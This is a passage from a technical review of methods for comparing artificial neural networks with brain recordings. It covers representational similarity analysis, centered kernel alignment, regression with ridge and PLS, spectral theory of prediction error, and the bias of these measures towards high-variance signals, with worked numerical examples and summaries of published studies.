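where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. XᵀY holds the inner product of each unit in one system with each unit in the other, and XᵀX and YᵀY do the same within each system. For the original and tripled systems, XᵀX has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 9 and 1, and XᵀY has 3 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. The score is (9 + 1) / (√2 × √82) = 0.78.

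This equals the whitened cosine in the table, and not by coincidence. Diedrichsen and colleagues proved that the two measures are identical when one uses ordinary distances and assumes equal, independent noise. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, reached the connection by another route. CKA can equally be computed from XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the inner products between the patterns for each pair of stimuli. If K is such a matrix, the squared distance between patterns i and j is

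dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

so distances and inner products carry the same information once a researcher has centred both. Centring here means adjusting an RDM so that every row and every column sums to zero, whereas Pearson correlation subtracts a single mean from the whole list. Cosine similarity between two centred RDMs of squared Euclidean distances is exactly linear CKA.

Williams (2025) gives a reason for centring in a later version of *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*. The uncentred cosine between two arrangements of three points in a plane is never below 1/3, however dissimilar they are, while the centred score can reach zero. He leaves open whether centring is desirable in general.

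Like Euclidean distance, CKA stays the same when a system's responses are rotated. It also stays the same when all of the system's units are multiplied by the same number, but other invertible linear transforms can change it, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual formula can inflate scores when there are few stimuli, and uses a corrected version for which a score near zero means no more agreement than chance. Such corrections usually address only the bias from sampling stimuli. Recording only some of a region's neurons introduces a further bias, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*.

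### Fitting weights to the network's features

Ordinary RSA uses the network's geometry without reweighting its features. Reweighting them can be justified because a network may contain the right features in the wrong proportions, and the recording method may distort the proportions measured in the brain, for instance if electrodes pick up some types of neuron more readily than others. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, observe that deep networks usually need weighted features to match brain responses well.

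*Reweighted RSA* gives each network feature a weight w that cannot be negative, and estimates the weights from brain data. With squared Euclidean distances, the predicted distance between stimuli i and j is

dᵢⱼ = w₁(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + w₂(xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂)² + …

where xᵢ₁ is feature 1's response to stimulus i. The predicted RDM is thus a weighted sum of RDMs, one per feature, and the researcher chooses the weights that bring it closest to the brain's. A feature here can be a single unit, and a coarser version assigns one weight to a whole layer.

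Suppose the original system in the example is the network and the tripled system is the brain. Unit 1 alone gives the distances 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and unit 2 alone gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Nine times the first list plus the second is 9, 1, 10, 10, 1 and 9, which matches the brain's distances exactly, so reweighting raises the correlation from 0.59 to 1.

But this reweighting works only because the network's units line up with the directions that need stretching. In the rotated network, each unit responds to a mixture of the two features. The predicted distance between A and B then equals that between A and C whatever the weights, although these distances are 9 and 1 in the brain, and the best possible correlation is still 0.59. Reweighted RSA therefore gives very different scores to the original and rotated networks, which ordinary RSA can't distinguish. Fitting the weights loses the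 invariance to rotation that made it unnecessary to match units.

Fitting also weakens the claim under test, because a high score then means only that some rescaling of the network's features has the brain's geometry. The weights can be zero, so a network with many features the brain lacks can still score well once the fit has removed them.

Giving each column of a network layer its own weight can lead to overfitting. A layer with 5,919 columns would have more weights than the 5,151 distances among 102 clips. Schütt and colleagues therefore fit the weights on some stimuli and some people, and score them on other stimuli in other people. This leaves fewer distances to predict in each test. An experiment with six stimuli, the minimum for their method, has three stimuli in each test and so only three distances. Distances between stimuli in different test sets don't count toward the score.

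A better fit does not necessarily make it easier to tell which model is right. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues simulated voxel responses from one set of features and compared that set with a rival that shared some of its features. They used a related procedure that fits weights from the features to each voxel before computing the RDM. This improved the fit to held-out data for both sets, but did not consistently help identify which set had generated the responses.

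### The assumptions

To read a high RSA score as evidence that a network and a brain region represent stimuli alike, one has to assume the following.

1. *The distances are what later stages of the system use.* If noise is equal in all directions, the distance between two patterns determines how well an ideal observer could tell them apart. In work with colleagues, Williams (2024) also showed that CKA measures the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two systems over a range of tasks. But the brain may perform only a few of those tasks, and discriminability levels off. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, points out that once two stimuli are almost perfectly distinguishable, moving them further apart changes little, yet RSA counts the change in full. Nor does a distance show that anything reads the information.

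2. *All the measured units count.* Every recorded unit contributes to the Euclidean distance, whether or not any later stage listens to it. Copies count as well: in the example, recording nine identical copies of unit 1 gives exactly the same distances as tripling its response. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves the corresponding result for linear CKA, where scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in the score. The RDM of a brain region therefore depends partly on which neurons the electrodes happened to reach.

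3. *The sampled stimuli are representative.* Suppose the experimenter had shown only stimuli that evoke the patterns (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0). Tripling unit 1 would then multiply every distance by nine and leave the correlation at 1, and so would removing unit 2 altogether. Schütt and colleagues treat the stimuli as a random sample and resample them to estimate how much the score would vary with a new set. This helps only if the experimenter drew the stimuli from the range that the conclusion covers, and it can't separate features that always occur together in that range.

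4. *Rotation does not matter.* Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, spell out what this leaves out: which neuron does what, where in the region it lies, and whether a few neurons carry a feature or many share it. In the example, a cell that receives input from unit 1 alone can read the first feature in the original system. After the rotation it would need input from both units, although the RDM is the same.

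## What does a linear regression from a network to a brain measure?

Linear regression fits a weight for every network unit, whereas ordinary RSA fits no weights. The regression score therefore depends on the network, the brain and how tightly the researcher constrains the weights.

### The procedure

The researcher fits the weights on the training stimuli, predicts the responses to the held-out stimuli, and compares the predictions with the measured responses using either their correlation or R². The researcher then corrects the result for the noise ceiling and summarises it across neurons or voxels, often with the median.

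Researchers should choose the layer using only the training stimuli, as Höfling and colleagues did. If they try 15 layers on the test stimuli and report the best one, its advantage over the others will be partly due to chance.

R² is the share of variance explained. Suppose a neuron's responses to three stimuli, measured from their mean, are −2, 0 and 2, and the predictions are −1, 0 and 1. The correlation is 1 because the predictions are proportional to the responses, but R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 because they are only half the size. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the mean every time.

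The noise correction requires repeated presentations of each stimulus. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) applied a common method to 103 neurons in the second visual area (V2). It split the presentations of each image in half, averaged each half and correlated the two averages. Each half has fewer repetitions than the full data, so the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), adjusts the correlation upwards. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the full average is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so noise makes up a quarter of its variance. A network whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with that average explains 36% of the total variance and 0.36/0.75, or 48%, of the explainable variance.

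### More units than stimuli

A network layer can have around a million units, while experiments with neurons typically use a few thousand stimuli or fewer. With so many more units than stimuli, infinitely many weighted sums of the units will usually fit the training responses exactly, including their noise.

For example, suppose there is one training stimulus. Two units each respond to it with 1, and a neuron responds with 4. The weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all fit perfectly. If a new stimulus evokes the pattern (1, 0) in the units, these weights predict neural responses of 4, 0 and 2, respectively. The training data don't determine which weights to use, so the researcher needs another rule for choosing them.

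*Ridge regression* prefers small weights. It minimises the average squared error on the training stimuli plus a penalty α times the sum of the squared weights. If X is the network's centred activity for K training stimuli and y is the centred response of one neuron, the solution is

β = (XᵀX/K + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/K

where I is the identity matrix. The effect is easiest to see along the network's principal components. Ridge regression multiplies the weight that an unpenalised fit would give a component by a shrinkage factor

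λ / (λ + α)

where λ is the component's variance, or eigenvalue. In the earlier example of a two-unit system, colour had variance 10 and shape had variance 1. The table gives the share of the fitted weight that each keeps.

| Penalty | Colour (variance 10) | Shape (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 91% |
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

Suppose a voxel responds equally strongly to colour and shape, with no noise. The network contains everything needed to predict its responses, but a regression with a penalty of 1 explains only 87% of their variance, even on the stimuli used for fitting. Nearly all of the unexplained 13% is due to shape.

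This preference has a good statistical reason. Noise in a neuron's responses makes the fitted weights uncertain, and the variance of an unpenalised weight is σ²/(Kλ), where σ² is the noise variance. The weight for shape is ten times as uncertain as the weight for colour, so shrinking it usually removes more error than it adds. This reasoning is about how hard a weight is to estimate, so it would still hold if shape mattered more than colour to the network's task.

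Researchers usually choose the penalty by testing several values on training stimuli left out of the fit. Höfling and colleagues tried 19 values from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹. If small components carry a reliable signal that helps to predict the brain, this procedure tends to give a smaller penalty. But the same penalty applies to every component, so it shrinks useful and useless components of the same size by the same proportion.

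*Partial least squares* (PLS) limits the number of directions instead. It finds a fixed number of weighted sums of network units that vary together with the brain responses as much as possible, then regresses the brain responses on these sums. The standard procedure on Brain-Score uses 25.

Unlike PCA, PLS uses the brain data to choose directions. For a voxel that responds only to shape, the first PLS direction in the example is shape, even though colour varies ten times as much. But for the voxel that responds equally to both, the first direction is mostly colour, because covariance grows with the size of the network's signal. That direction explains 60% of the voxel's variance, and the first two together explain 100%. PLS with every direction included is the same as ordinary least squares.

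### What the weights can undo

Regression without a penalty gives the same predictions after any invertible linear transform of the network's activity. If the transform replaces X with XA, the weights A⁻¹β give the same predictions as β did before. Tripling one unit's response therefore doesn't change the predictions, although it lowered the RSA score in the four-stimulus example. Making a signal a thousand times smaller wouldn't change them either, as long as the activity had no noise.

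One reason for this leniency, as with reweighted RSA, is that a mismatch in proportions may come from the measurement. Another is that a neuron in the next area could reweight its inputs, as the regression does. But two networks can both score perfectly even if a feature dominates in one and is barely present in the other, or if one has a dedicated unit for each feature and the other mixes them.

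One network trained to predict activity in mouse visual cortex from video matched the neurons partly by taking weighted sums of many specialised units that were individually unlike them. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) arranged the network's units by their responses to moving patterns and compared the arrangement with that of real neurons. In the first visual area (V1), neurons varied smoothly from one kind of response to another. In the network's readout stage, the units fell into separate clusters, each with its own nearly uniform response. The network's outputs, which are weighted sums of these units, varied smoothly and came closest to the arrangement in V1, though many still had brief responses that did not match the recordings.

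Regression is less lenient when units outnumber stimuli. Many sets of weights then fit the training data, and researchers commonly choose the set with the smallest weights, which ridge regression also approaches as its penalty falls to zero. In the one-stimulus example, the smallest weights are (2, 2), which predict 2 for the new stimulus. If the network's first unit responds three times as strongly, the smallest weights that fit become (1.2, 0.4), and the prediction for the new stimulus rises to 3.6. A larger signal can make the same contribution with a smaller weight, so choosing small weights favours large signals even when the researcher sets no penalty.

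### Why the direction of prediction matters

Suppose a network represents colour and shape, as in the example, and a brain region represents only colour. Given enough stimuli, regression from the network to the region predicts the region's responses perfectly and gives shape a weight of zero. Regression from the region to the network recovers nothing about shape. The network-to-brain score therefore does not fall when the network has features that the brain lacks, whereas the RSA score does fall and is the same in both directions.

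Thompson and colleagues argue that an unambiguous description of what a brain region represents would need the network to predict the region and the region to predict the network, with no variance left unexplained in either direction. A high score for predicting the network from the region isn't enough, since the region in the example explains 91% of the network's variance but lacks one of the network's two features.

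The choice of predictor also affects comparisons between networks and people. Höfling and colleagues found that, with regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region, but they saw no similar result with RSA. A network supplies thousands of columns free of measurement noise, while another person's voxels are noisy. That difference alone makes the brain a worse predictor, so a network can score higher without resembling a person's brain more closely than another person's brain does.

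### What determines the prediction error

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out how the error of a ridge regression depends on the network, the brain responses and the number of training stimuli. Their formula has two main ingredients. One is the network's eigenvalues, λᵢ. The other is the alignment Wᵢ, which is the share of the brain's response variance that follows the network's ith principal component across the stimuli. In the notation used here, the expected error, as a fraction of the brain's response variance, is

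error = [1 / (1 − γ)] × Σ Wᵢ (1 − sᵢ)², with sᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

The factor sᵢ is the shrinkage factor with the researcher's penalty replaced by an effective penalty κ, which is larger because the training set is limited. If the researcher sets no penalty and there are more components than training stimuli, κ is the value that makes the shrinkage factors add up to p, the number of training stimuli. The regression can thus learn p components' worth of signal, and it learns most about the components with the largest eigenvalues. The term γ accounts for the extra error from fitting a finite sample and equals the sum of the squared shrinkage factors, divided by p.

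Suppose a network's activity has 100 components with variance 10 and 100 with variance 1, and we fit an unpenalised regression on 100 stimuli. Then κ is 3.16, so the large components keep 76% of their weight and the small ones keep 24%. If the brain's responses follow the large components, the expected error is 16% of the responses' variance. If they follow the small ones, it is 158%, which is worse than always guessing the mean. With 150 stimuli, the errors fall to 2% and 89%. The network contains all of the brain's signal in both cases, but an experiment with few stimuli can detect this only if the signal has high variance in the network.

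Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 vision networks, using published recordings of macaque responses to 135 textures in V1 and V2 and to 3,200 images of objects in V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). When they trained the regressions on 60% of the stimuli with almost no penalty, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in error across layers in V4 and IT, and 90% in V1 and V2. The theory assumes that brain responses are free of noise, and it becomes less accurate when either the training or the test set is small.

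Because eigenvalues and alignment enter the formula separately, the researchers could combine one network's eigenvalues with another's alignment and calculate the error. They did this for ResNet50, a standard image network, before and after training. For IT, the trained network's alignment lowered the error whichever eigenvalues they paired it with, while using the trained eigenvalues made no appreciable difference. Training therefore improved prediction because the network's main directions of variation better matched those of the brain responses. When the researchers compared early and late layers, they found that the alignment of late layers reduced the error for IT, but that the advantage of early layers for V1 came from their eigenvalues.

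Networks with the same total error can also differ in how that error is spread across components. Suppose one network has an error of 0.1 along each of four components and another has 0.4 along a single component. Both total 0.4, so they get the same score. Canatar and colleagues summarise the difference with a dimension, which is 4 for the first network and 1 for the second. They found that this dimension varied among networks with similar scores, though less than they had expected.

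Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found a similar ambiguity in which parts of the brain's responses a network predicts. They used fMRI responses from eight people to 515 images and identified the response dimensions in each visual area that could be predicted from one set of repetitions of the images to another. In some cases, trained networks and networks with random weights predicted the responses about equally well overall but recovered different dimensions.

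The number of training stimuli can change the ranking of layers. Canatar and colleagues plotted IT error against the number of training images for several layers of ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family. One late layer had the lowest error with few images and the highest with many. This can happen because, according to the formula, small components contribute little until there are enough stimuli to learn their weights.

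The choice of stimuli also matters, because the eigenvalues depend on it. In one network, the eigenvalues of early layers fell more slowly than those of late layers when the stimuli were textures, and faster when they were objects. A regression that accurately predicts responses to held-out photographs may therefore do poorly on other kinds of images. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report that networks that accurately predict responses to natural images vary widely in how well researchers can use them to design images that control neurons.

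### The dispute over dimensionality

If regression learns large components first, a network that spreads its variance over many components might have an advantage, because more of them would be large enough for the regression to use and some of those would probably match the brain. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) tested this in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* using effective dimensionality, the count of components that share the variance.

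One study measured effective dimensionality in 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks, mostly ResNets, using 10,000 photographs. It then reduced each layer to 1,000 principal components and used partial least squares (PLS) regression with 25 directions to predict the responses of 168 recording sites in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex to 3,200 images of objects. Effective dimensionality had a strong positive correlation with how well a layer predicted held-out responses.

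The researchers also checked simpler explanations for the relation. It held among trained networks and among untrained ones. It also held when they compared the same layer across networks, which kept the depth and the number of units constant. Testing on held-out images ruled out overfitting. They found a similar relation in fMRI responses to pictures of objects in the lateral occipital region of four people, but not in macaque V1. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) had found a modest correlation between the number of features and scores in V4 (0.46), and none in IT, which suggests that the raw number of units is a poor substitute for effective dimensionality.

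Elmoznino and Bonner interpret the result as evidence that rich, varied features make networks good models of high-level visual cortex. They also found that layers with higher effective dimensionality were better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 examples each. On this view, high dimensionality helps with learning new categories, which real visual systems also have to do, so its link with brain scores may not be an artifact of the regression.

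Canatar and colleagues examined an earlier version of this work and found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of their four areas. Part of the disagreement comes from how each team measured dimensionality. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in an image, and Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each filter's responses over all positions before measuring dimensionality. When Canatar and colleagues did the same, a fairly strong relation appeared in IT. But averaging also increased the prediction errors, so they concluded that it discards important variation.

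Elmoznino and Bonner argue that the averaging lets them measure how many kinds of feature a layer has, separately from how smoothly each varies across the image. They report that the relation is weaker without it, but in the same direction. Conwell and colleagues found no correlation between effective dimensionality and brain scores across a varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that different architectures shape the eigenvalues in ways unrelated to what the network has learned, so effective dimensionality is comparable only between similar architectures. This is a reasonable explanation for the conflicting results, but it limits the finding. Effective dimensionality may help explain why one ResNet predicts IT better than another, but not why networks of different designs get different scores.

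In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (2024), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues argue more broadly that the field never settled what makes a good model of the brain and adopted predictive accuracy as a proxy. By selecting networks for high scores, researchers may then have rediscovered properties that suit linear regression but have little to do with the brain. The paper describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

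Effective dimensionality is a plausible example of such a property. Suppose a brain region represents one of 100 features, and each network represents a random selection of them. A network with 10 features has a 10% chance of including the right one, and a network with 90 has a 90% chance. The larger network will usually predict the region better, even though its design is no closer to the brain's. Elmoznino and Bonner acknowledge a version of this point. Their simulations imply that high-dimensional networks should generally predict brain activity better even if that activity is low-dimensional, so the correlation they found cannot show that the brain's activity is also high-dimensional.

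Other evidence suggests that dimensionality alone doesn't explain the scores. Elmoznino and Bonner found the same trend with RSA, which fits no weights, so the trend doesn't depend on regression's freedom to choose among many features. In Canatar and colleagues' swaps, training improved the IT scores through alignment with the brain responses, which the eigenvalues do not determine. A high regression score in IT therefore depends on which features the network represents, as well as on how many.

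Schaeffer and colleagues also base their criticism on models of grid cells, which lie near the hippocampus and fire when an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced locations. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, by Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, examined claims that networks trained to keep track of position explain the grid-cell circuit. According to the critics, the networks that best predicted recordings from it disagreed with some of its key properties. This case shows that a network can score high despite known errors, but not how often this happens in visual cortex.

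A more direct test is to change a network's score without changing its function. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) took the top vision network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and altered its internal activity while holding its outputs fixed. The network's regression score on the macaque IT data could be moved anywhere from 0.618 to 0.719, a range of 0.101. The scores of the trained networks in the comparison differed by only 0.075, so networks with the same outputs can differ in score by as much as these trained networks do on the leaderboard.

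## Why do these tools treat the largest signals as the most important?

To infer what a system computes from its activity, a researcher has to assume something about how the two are related. Lampinen and colleagues called this a linking assumption in 2024. The following year, Lampinen and colleagues pointed out that researchers who use PCA, RSA or regression for this assume that variance explained is a good proxy for a signal's importance.

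The 2024 paper computes variance explained over all the units of a layer together, using held-out stimuli. A signal's importance is how much the system's output depends on it. Variance explained and importance can differ because a later stage may give a small signal a large weight and a large signal no weight.

### Where variance enters the formulas

PCA ranks directions by variance, so the assumption enters as soon as a researcher reads the first components as the main ones. For the other tools, it helps to break both systems into principal components. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the first system's components and μ₁, μ₂, … those of the second's. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation, across stimuli, between component i of the first system and component j of the second. The formulas that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give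 for three common scores then become

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

Regression R² = Σ λᵢ rᵢⱼ² / Σ λᵢ

CCA = Σ rᵢⱼ² / p

where the sums in the numerators run over all pairs of components. The regression predicts the first system from the second without a penalty. CCA is canonical correlation analysis, which is SVCCA without the step that discards small components. The version here averages the squared correlations between the matched weighted sums, and p is the number of components in the smaller system. All three scores add up the same squared correlations. CKA weights them by the variances in both systems, regression by the variances in the target only, and CCA by neither.

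Suppose two systems each represent two features, one with variance 10 and one with variance 1. The systems share one feature, and all the features are independent. The shared feature may have variance 10 in both systems, variance 1 in both, or variance 10 in one and 1 in the other.

| Score | Large in both | Small in both | Large in the first, small in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100/101 = 0.99 | 1/101 = 0.01 | 10/101 = 0.10 |
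| Regression, predicting the first system | 10/11 = 0.91 | 1/11 = 0.09 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every column, the systems share exactly half of their features. CKA nevertheless ranges from almost perfect agreement to almost none.

RSA gives the same numbers as CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances and centred RDMs. The large feature has only ten times the variance of the small one, but it counts a hundred times as much because RSA compares how distances vary from pair to pair. If the two features have the same distribution apart from scale, squared differences along the large feature are ten times as big, so their variance across pairs is a hundred times as big. Using plain distances weakens the effect only a little. If each feature has two equally common values and there are many stimuli, the Pearson correlation between the two systems' plain distances is about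 0.94 when the systems share the large feature and 0.04 when they share the small one.

The last column shows that unpenalised regression is unaffected by how large a signal is in the predictor. A ridge penalty of 1 would lower the 0.91 to 0.68, because it shrinks the weights of small components most.

Regression can also stop favouring large signals in the target if each feature has its own unit. A researcher could then scale every unit to variance 1, or score each unit separately and average the results. Both features would count equally, and the regression score would be 0.5 in every column. This doesn't work when units mix features. In the earlier system in which two units both responded to colour and shape, each unit had a variance of 5.5, so scaling them would change nothing. A network that represented only colour would explain 91% of the variance of either unit. Taking the median score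 over neurons, as many studies do, therefore still favours large signals if most neurons mix features.

### Reasons to expect large signals to matter

One reason is that the same amount of noise obscures a small signal more than a large one. Suppose each feature in the example has two equally common values and noise of variance 1. From a single presentation, a later stage will misread the small feature about 16% of the time and the large one less than 0.1% of the time. Representing a feature strongly therefore helps a brain use it quickly and reliably. But reliability depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so a small signal can be just as easy to read if it lies in a direction with little noise. Most artificial networks respond identically each time an input is repeated, so a later layer can recover even a very small signal by giving it a large enough weight.

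For artificial networks, a better argument is based on how they learn. Kornblith and colleagues point out that networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, learn first along the directions in which their input varies most, citing results for linear networks and very wide non-linear ones. A later layer should therefore learn to use a strong signal sooner than a weak one.

Neurons also use a lot of energy to produce strong signals, so a brain could save energy by dropping any that it did not use. This is only a loose argument for treating variance as a measure of importance, because energy use depends mainly on a neuron's average firing rate. A neuron that alternates between 0 and 20 spikes per second fires as often overall as one that stays at 10, but its responses vary far more. In an artificial network, a unit normally takes the same amount of computation whatever its value.

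Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether weighting by variance helps to identify matching layers. They trained ten copies of an image network from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the version of CCA in the table 10.6%. But in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well, and the same version of CCA was among the best.

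The test shows that large signals are reproducible and differ from layer to layer, but it doesn't show whether the network's output depends on them. The layer just before the output provides more direct evidence. There, the copies agreed along only about ten directions, mostly those with the largest variance, and the networks had ten classes to tell apart. The large shared signals probably reflect the task, at least in that layer.

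### Movement signals in mouse cortex

In a brain, a large signal may have little to do with the task under study. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (2019), Musall, Kaufman and colleagues trained mice to report whether a series of clicks or flashes came from the left or the right. A mouse grabbed two handles to start a trial and licked one of two spouts to answer. Meanwhile, the researchers filmed the mouse and measured activity across the upper surface of its cortex with a fluorescent protein that brightens when neurons are active.

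They then used ridge regression to predict the activity from three groups of variables. Task variables included the stimulus and the animal's choice. Instructed movements were those the task required, such as licking and grabbing the handles. Uninstructed movements were the other movements the sensors and cameras recorded, such as whisking and nose movements. For each group, the researchers measured how much variance it predicted alone, and how much less the full model predicted when they shuffled that group's variables in time. This drop measures the group's unique contribution, because the other groups can still predict any variance they share with it. They repeated the analysis on more than 13,000 individual neurons in ten mice.

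| Variables | Cortical surface, alone | Cortical surface, unique | Single neurons, alone | Single neurons, unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 17.6% | 2.9% | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| Instructed movements | 17.3% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% | 32.6% | 21.2% |

Although the mice were experts at the task, uninstructed movements uniquely explained six times as much variance as the task variables across the cortical surface, and about twelve times as much in single neurons. Judging importance by variance would suggest that the cortex was mainly occupied with these movements. That might be true, since a brain has to control its body and allow for the effects of its own movements. But the decision about left or right would then be a small signal in the recordings, even though the animal's reward depended on it.

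Most comparisons with networks average the responses to repeated presentations, which removes the effects of movements that occur at random times. In Musall and colleagues' data, the task variables alone predicted the trial averages almost perfectly. But averaging doesn't remove the effects of movements that occur at the same point in every trial. These were common enough for uninstructed movements to account for about 83% of the variance that the task variables could predict. In a frontal motor area, uninstructed movements best explained some of the average activity while the animal waited to respond. Researchers could easily have mistaken this activity for part of the decision. In the first visual area, by contrast, the stimulus explained most features of the average response.

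The finding may not extend to the recordings that researchers most often use to evaluate vision networks. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* used a similar analysis on macaques and found that body and face movements explained very little of the variability in the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3/V3A. The movements appeared to explain more when the experimenters did not control what fell on the retina, presumably because eye movements change the image. Movement signals also vary within the mouse brain. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 50,000 neurons and found stronger signals in areas closer to the motor output.

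Sources other than movement can also produce large signals that carry little information about the task. According to *The geometry of cognition* (2026), leading principal components can reflect changes that occur on every trial regardless of the stimulus, such as the passage of time, while the task variables lie in other components.

### What a score near 1 can leave out

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated how much of a brain recording a model has to capture to score well. They started with a table of random numbers the same size as the recording and repeatedly adjusted the numbers until the table's similarity score was close to 1. Along the way, they measured how well the table captured each principal component of the recording. They also trained linear decoders to read the task variables from the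 table. They used five sets of recordings from monkeys, covering visual, frontal and motor areas.

In two of the experiments, monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the dots' colour or their direction of motion. The monkeys had to keep track of this cue to do the task, and a decoder could identify it from activity in their frontal cortex. But for recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in controlling eye movements, tables with a CKA score close to 1 carried less information about the cue than the recordings did. The same was true of tables that scored close to 1 on regression with neither a penalty nor held-out data. Even with both, some penalties gave scores near 1 to tables that encoded the task variables less well than the recordings did.

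The reason appears to be the order in which the tables acquired the components. For every measure, they acquired the component with the largest variance first. With CKA, they acquired the smaller ones only once the score was already high, and the decoders needed at least several components to recover all the task information. To test the role of variance, Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random data whose components had the same variances. The tables acquired these components at nearly the same scores as before, so the order depended mainly on the variances and hardly at all on what the components represented.

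Some measures are less biased towards large components than CKA. *Angular Procrustes* finds the rotation that best lines up two tables and turns the remaining angle between them into a score from 0 to 1. The cosine of that angle is a score in its own right, *normalised Bures similarity* (NBS). Suppose we take a system with one component of variance 10 and one of variance 1, and replace the small component with unrelated noise of the same variance. Comparing the altered system with the original gives

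| Score | Small component replaced | Large component replaced |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| NBS | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.73 | 0.06 |

CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while NBS depends on the variance itself. Angular Procrustes is even more sensitive to a small loss, because near a perfect match a small drop in the cosine means a large change in angle. Cloos and colleagues made the same replacement in all five recordings, one component at a time, and the scores closely followed these formulas. They also found that a high angular Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

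The threshold for a good score depends on the measure and the recording. In one frontal recording, the score at which a decoder could recover 90% of the information about the cue ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. For angular Procrustes alone, it was about 0.5 in that recording and 0.8 in the frontal eye field. When the researchers compared networks trained on the dots task with the two frontal recordings, the choice of measure affected which network was most similar. It also affected whether the networks beat a baseline made by averaging the recording over all conditions, which keeps each neuron's typical time course but removes the differences between stimuli and between choices.

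These experiments show that a high score can coexist with missing task information, but not that this is common among trained networks. The artificial tables only had to score well, whereas a network that performs the dots task must represent the cue somehow. Cloos and colleagues also acknowledge that the order in which components appeared may partly reflect their optimisation method. The replacement experiment avoids this problem because it involves no optimisation. Cloos and colleagues also cite 2021 work by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, who altered trained networks, for instance by removing principal components, and found that CKA changed mainly when they removed the top ones.

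### Why ignoring variance is no remedy

CCA avoids favoring large signals by giving every component equal weight, but many components carry only noise, and these count as much as the rest. Suppose two systems share two features, and each also has 98 directions of noise unrelated to the other's. Even with unlimited stimuli, CCA gives them a score of 2/100, or 0.02, although both represent the same features.

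With few stimuli, CCA instead overstates similarity, because noise in one system correlates by chance with noise in the other. Two unrelated systems with 100 directions each have an expected CCA score of 0.10 with 1,001 stimuli, and a score of exactly 1 with 101. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that if a measure stays the same under every invertible linear transform, it can't distinguish between systems whose activity has as many dimensions as there are stimuli. The comparison of film clips described earlier had 5,919 columns for each network layer and only 102 test clips, so CCA would have been useless there unless the number of dimensions was reduced first.

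Another problem with weighting all directions equally is that some have no effect on the output. Lampinen and colleagues consider a network that outputs two features through two units. Each output is a weighted sum of the preceding layer's activity, so at most two directions of that activity can affect the output. If that layer has 100 units, the other 98 directions have no effect, and a measure that weighted all directions equally would almost entirely reflect those 98.

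One compromise is to weight large components less heavily than CKA does, as NBS and angular Procrustes do. Kornblith and colleagues leave open which weighting is best. Presenting the same stimuli repeatedly can also help separate small, reliable signals from noise, but the system may not use a signal even if it is reliable. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better measure alone can solve the problem. They found similar biases with cosine similarity, which depends less obviously on variance, and they expect similar biases in measures that match individual units by correlation.

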